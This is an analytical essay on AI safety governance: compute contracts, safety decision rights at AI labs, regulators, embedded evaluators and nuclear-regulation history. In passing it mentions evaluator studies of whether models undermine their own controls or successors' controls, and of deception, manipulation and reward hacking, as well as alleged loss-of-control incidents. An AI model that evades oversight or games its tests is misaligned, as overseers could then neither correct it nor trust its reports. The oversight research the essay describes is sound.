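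Compute contracts that cannot be cancelled can affect a safety decision even if no cloud company asks for a faster launch. A developer that pauses training still has to pay for the chips, so pausing saves it almost nothing, and another training run looks cheap. A developer that could cancel its contracts would at least save money by waiting.

The reported terms of the contracts don't oblige Anthropic to train any particular model. It could use the same chips to serve customers, test models or study alignment, so the pressure should be slight for a delay of weeks and much greater for a delay of years. By a rough estimate from the reported figures, the Google, Amazon and Microsoft payments would come to about $2.6 billion a month if spread evenly. SpaceXAI's capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, bringing the total to about $5.7 billion a month.

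At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, by thezvi's reading of the filing. That would cover those four contracts for about 23 months if the company had no revenue and no other expenses, such as salaries, electricity and chip leases. But revenue would continue, because customers would keep using the existing models. The third-quarter revenue figure averages $5.6 billion a month, nearly what the four contracts would cost.

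Anthropic could therefore easily afford the six weeks by which it postponed its next model, and probably several months. A pause lasting years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, would be much harder to afford. Customers can leave at short notice and would have good reason to move to a rival's better model. Anthropic's payments are fixed, and the revenue that covers them depends on keeping its models close to the best available.

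Money can also favour caution. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving any company's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. It also tells investors that it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A company with fixed bills has a strong interest in preventing the government from switching off its product, as it did with Fable 5. But these costs are uncertain and may fall on another company, while the payment to Google is due every year.

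A prospectus is limited evidence of a company's priorities. Companies routinely include long lists of risks, notes Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Another professor, David Hsu, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The filing shows that Anthropic knows about this conflict but gives little indication of how the company would resolve it. thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the industry does, but also thinks the company is understating to investors how much it would give up for safety. In November, Anthropic unilaterally postponed its next model.

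### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records of Anthropic's policy changes would be dated drafts and the papers its board saw. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes and the board approves them. For the May 2025 change, investigators would need to know when somebody first suggested excluding more insiders, and whether the security team had by then reported that it could not meet the broader standard. A proposal made before Opus 4 had a launch date would be strong evidence that the schedule did not drive the change, while one made a few days after a failed assessment would be strong evidence that it did.

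There may also be written records of how contracts and safety decisions affected each other. Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. Its example is a partnership to deploy models, so it is unclear whether the duty covered a $110 billion agreement for computing power. Notes from any review of that agreement should show whether anyone asked what would happen to the payments during a long pause. The full contract would show whether Anthropic negotiated any relief for a halt on safety grounds, and what it gave up in return.

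For OpenAI's shortened tests, researchers could compare the original testing plan with the hours testers actually got, then look for dangers that surfaced after release and that the omitted tests would probably have caught. For its pauses, they could compare the release schedules from before and after each one, because two weeks without reinforcement learning disrupted the plan very little if the schedule already had two weeks to spare. OpenAI could also publish the evidence its leaders had on 28 August and 1 October, when they allowed training to restart, along with any conditions they had set beforehand.

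Even complete records of these cases would miss requirements that were dropped before they became public. Companies announce pauses, which make them look responsible, and they have to publish changes to a public policy. They don't announce that staff decided against proposing a requirement because the chips were already on order. To find such cases, an investigator would have to compare the safety team's rejected proposals with the development plan from the same day.

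## Who sets the requirements and who can stop a project

Whether a safety team's proposal is adopted depends a good deal on who can overrule the team. In AI companies, that person is usually also responsible for the schedule. An executive who has promised to release a model in March and must also decide whether it is safe enough to release has a conflict of interest, however conscientious they are. Giving the two responsibilities to different people helps only if the person responsible for safety can stop a project without losing their job.

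The table asks the same four questions of each body. Where a body can't stop work, the last column gives whoever controls its position.

| Body | Who writes the requirement | Who sets the schedule | Who can stop work | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Anthropic's executives | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The board, for the chief executive; the policy doesn't specify for the Officer |
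| OpenAI | Safety staff, lawyers and executives | OpenAI's executives | Chief executive, senior reviewers of reinforcement learning runs, and a board committee for releases | Chief executive, for staff; the foundation's board, for the committee |
| Google DeepMind | The company | Google's executives | Executives, after review by internal councils | Google's executives |
| EU AI Office | EU legislators, though developers choose many thresholds | Developers | European Commission, within the EU | European Commission |
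| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The centre, as voluntary guidance | Developers | Nobody at the centre | Department of Commerce |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, as advice | Developers | Nobody at the institute | UK government |
| Auditors under Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, which hires the auditor |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the law protects whistleblowers |
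| White House Accord | The signatories and the White House, in general terms | The signatories | The signatories | The signatories |
| Evaluators embedded in laboratories | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, which chooses its evaluators |

### Decision rights at Anthropic

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about developing or deploying a model. They approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

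The policy doesn't specify who judges whether that role is "major". In practice, the two executives whose reasoning is in question probably do. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. If both must approve a model, the Officer has a veto, but if the chief executive's view prevails, the Officer is only an adviser.

The policy gives the Officer considerable authority, which includes approving development and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts and making sure that safety work has enough resources. But it doesn't specify who appoints the Officer or who can dismiss them. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Being a founder makes him harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but his job as chief science officer also gives him a large stake in the research schedule.

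Other parts of the policy make it difficult for two people to decide quietly, though none of them lets an employee who objects stop a model. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports. Staff can report a breach to an executive who doesn't work for the Officer, and a board member receives complaints about the Officer's own conduct. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its decisions were sensible.

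The Trust has more influence over who runs Anthropic than over its models. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually elect a majority of its directors, who could replace the chief executive. That process is far too slow to stop a particular training run. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and by December 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

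These arrangements are also voluntary. Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate compliance documents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, an outside authority would find it hardest to enforce the decisions made earliest in a model's life.

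### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of staff that reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, so the person responsible for the schedule can overrule the group. The September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning are stronger in this respect because they give several senior leaders a veto over a run. But those leaders are employees, and one of them, the chief scientist, has research goals to meet.

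The board's Safety and Security Committee can act more independently. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even for a model within OpenAI's own thresholds. It belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and Delaware's attorney general made the committee's authority a condition of not opposing OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. However, the committee's part-time directors can halt a release only if somebody tells them about the problem in time. Anthropic's policy gives its board no comparable role in ordinary decisions.

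The committee has less control over the text of the requirements. OpenAI lets its safety leaders, lawyers and executives propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with Californian and European law. The legal department runs the process, and the committee sees material changes "for oversight". OpenAI has 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons, so it could release a model under an altered requirement before publishing either. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy and must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

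The May 2026 framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. They may know the models better than a separate team would, but because they are spread out, any one group is less likely to notice that several moderate risks add up to a serious one.

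OpenAI has made it technically easier to stop work. Its "Control Room" can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so projects don't need their own off switches. Research teams don't run that infrastructure, so a team in a hurry can't disable the system. Someone still has to give the order and justify it afterward.

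In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was not over a particular safety requirement, but it showed that a board can have the legal right to remove a chief executive without being able to make the removal last. Other formal powers may be limited in the same way.

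### Google DeepMind's councils

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability. An internal council of senior staff, such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviews and approves the plan. The council could delay a model by withholding approval, but the framework doesn't specify what happens if executives disagree, or protect a member who refuses to approve. Because Google DeepMind is part of Google, it also has no independent shareholders or trustees of its own to appeal to.

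### Regulators and public institutes

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the public bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot directly stop a training run outside the EU, but a developer that wants European customers has a reason to consider its requirements before training ends.

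The AI Office has two weaknesses as an independent regulator. It is small for its task. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at a little over 125, and many of them work on other matters. It is also a department of the Commission, which is trying to build up a European AI industry and has set out to raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres. The officials who regulate models and those who promote computing capacity ultimately answer to the same commissioners.

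In the United States, the body with the expertise to test AI models is separate from the officials who can stop them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to block one. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, and CAISI officials who find a problem depend on political superiors to act on it.

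The Commerce Department used export law to stop Claude Fable 5, and ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for federal rules, so it has an interest in describing the current arrangement as arbitrary. If the claim is even roughly accurate, the administration can veto a release without having set a requirement that developers can plan for.

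Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, more than CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. Developers don't pay for its work, so it can publish an unwelcome result without losing a client. But it could lose access to a developer's models, because it has no statutory right to see them. It is also part of the government department responsible for attracting technology investment.

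### Auditors in state law and the White House Accord

The yearly outside audits under Illinois's law have no track record yet. An audit could reveal that a company ignored its safety requirements, but the company writes those requirements, and the audit may come months after a key decision. The company also hires the auditor and can choose a different one next time.

California's SB 53 is weaker on this point. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't have to use any. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can still go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations yet. A lawsuit can make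 internal records public, including any that would show whether a schedule overrode a requirement, but usually long after the release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. All three would be useful, but the accord is voluntary, unenforceable in court, and lets each company set its own schedule.

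The accord may also have given companies an easier promise to keep. On 12 September, Altman pledged to give evaluators employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, it presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

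### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but spends weeks or months inside a developer. The main reason for this arrangement, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outsiders used to test the finished model shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model does not see.

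Anthropic's first choice of evaluator showed how hard it is to arrange independence. It picked Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and agreed to pay for the work. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy bars formal reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. Faculty isn't one of those reviewers, but its business ties to Anthropic would make it an awkward choice for that role.

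Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. Some of the companies' concern is reasonable, because a company can't hand its training methods to people who may soon work for a competitor. But evaluators often need to discuss those methods to explain a risk.

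The resulting terms vary a great deal:

| Evaluator and developer | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
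| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |
| METR at OpenAI | First, misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – |
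| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The limits and publication rights in the table come from a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is still barred from seeing model architecture, which could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

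OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a narrower job, checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Neither assessor's job includes judging whether OpenAI should delay a model.

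OpenAI controls much of what Apollo can learn from staff. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on the pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams.

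The rule on quoting employees could be the most important of these restrictions. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had cut a test short to meet a launch date, Apollo would not be allowed to publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that a test had been cut short to meet a launch date.

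Evaluators are also short of people and time, which limits how much employee-like access helps them. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

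No evaluator's published terms give it the power to stop training or release. Evaluators' influence comes from what they publish, and perhaps from executives' wish to avoid an embarrassing report. That influence could be considerable at a company about to list its shares. Amodei now wants more than a voluntary system, and includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for federal law.

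### What happened to the Atomic Energy Commission

Writers on AI governance often cite the US Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. In 1954 Congress told the commission to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Utilities then ordered larger and larger reactors. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered units of more than 1,000 megawatts, when no commercial reactor running in the country was a third of that size. The commission's safety staff had to judge designs well beyond anyone's operating experience, for an industry their own agency was trying to create.

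The commission first tried separate reporting lines. From 1961 its regulatory staff had their own director, who did not report to the general manager in charge of the development programmes. But both reported to the same commissioners, and the division developing reactors controlled the money for safety research until 1973. In the mid-1960s scientists updating an earlier study found that an accident at one of the new large reactors could be far worse than the published estimate, and the commission did not release the results for years. Hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own experts had doubts that it had left out of its official statements.

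Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety rules, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development. The regulators no longer had to promote the industry, and they gained their own research office. Commissioners served fixed terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

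The split changed less than its reputation suggests. The NRC inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff, and the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude persisted. Nearly every reactor operating in the United States today was ordered before the split, so the NRC could impose changes on those plants, often at great expense, but had no say in the earlier rush to build bigger reactors. The commissioners' protection from dismissal also proved fragile when President Trump removed one of them in June 2025 without citing any of the legal grounds for removal.

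The comparison with nuclear regulation fails in a basic respect because the United States has no public authority that can refuse a licence for frontier AI. The Atomic Energy Commission was such an authority, so Congress could create an independent regulator by dividing it. In AI, private companies promote the technology, hold the expertise and set most of the requirements. Separating these roles would mean either reorganising the companies or building a regulator from nothing. Nuclear regulators also inherited experts from national laboratories and reviewed a reactor's design before anyone built it, whereas the decisive facts about an AI model emerge after training.

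The case applies quite closely to public bodies that both regulate and promote AI, such as the European Commission and the US Commerce Department. It also suggests that governments should separate the two functions before companies place their largest orders.

### Separate reporting lines

The simplest change a company could make is to have its head of safety report to a board committee that sets their pay and has sole power to dismiss them. American rules already require part of this at large banks, where the chief risk officer must report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The nuclear case suggests that the head of safety should not ultimately report to people who are also responsible for the schedule. A board is responsible for nearly everything, including the schedule, so the committee should at least consist of members with no stake in the launch.

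The usual objection to separating safety staff from research teams is that the safety staff lose expertise. The people who train a model notice odd behaviour first, and they may stop mentioning it to colleagues they regard as inspectors. A company could reduce this problem by letting safety staff work alongside the research teams while someone outside those teams decides the safety staff's pay and promotion. That arrangement would make the dispersal of work that OpenAI has described less worrying.

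A head of safety also needs to be able to stop a run without it being too expensive. One option is to let that person halt a run alone for a few days and require several people to approve a restart. At the earlier estimate of $3.6 million a day for idle hardware, a three-day false alarm would waste about $11 million, which a large developer can afford several times a year. The harder problem is the damage to someone's standing after three false alarms, so protection from dismissal matters as much as the power to halt a run.

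### An outside veto

An outside authority, such as a regulator or a court acting at a regulator's request, as in Anthropic's draft bill, is better protected from a company's management. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that an independent evaluator's assessment should support any request to block a model. That would give embedded evaluators an indirect role in stopping work, but it would also give developers a much stronger reason to choose friendly ones.

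Like licensing, a veto over projects can be criticized for causing delay and concentrating power. The second objection is more serious, because an official could even use the veto to demand access to a model for the government's own purposes. Having evaluators establish the facts, a regulator request a halt and a judge rule on the request reduces that danger but takes longer. For emergencies, the temporary measures in Anthropic's framework seem the most defensible compromise.

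### Independent funding

Evaluators would be freer to criticise developers if developers paid into a common fund and somebody else chose the evaluators. A levy of 0.1 per cent on revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion. That is more than six times what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor.

Money is only one source of capture, though. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a developer or might like to. A regulator who spends every day with one company's engineers also tends to adopt their view of what is normal. For example, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Cooling-off periods between jobs would help, but they would put off some of the best candidates. A fund also wouldn't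 secure access to models, records and staff, so it would have to come with a legal right to that access.

### Requirements approved before budgets

Under the most ambitious design, a board could not approve a large compute contract until an independent body had approved the safety requirements for the models the company planned to train with it. None of the company policies described here has such a rule. Anthropic's comes closest, because it requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts.

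The order of approval matters because a safety team with no settled budget has to compete with product teams every quarter. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Nobody outside management had the right to enforce this promise. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

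But a body that could block the contract would in effect control the company's growth. It might refuse too often, or approve a vague requirement to avoid a fight over tens of billions of dollars. Its approval, like a licence before pretraining, would work best for things a company can settle early. The body could require the budget to cover isolation and monitoring, the development plan to leave time for outside testing, and the contract not to make a safety pause ruinous, all of which directors could check before signing.
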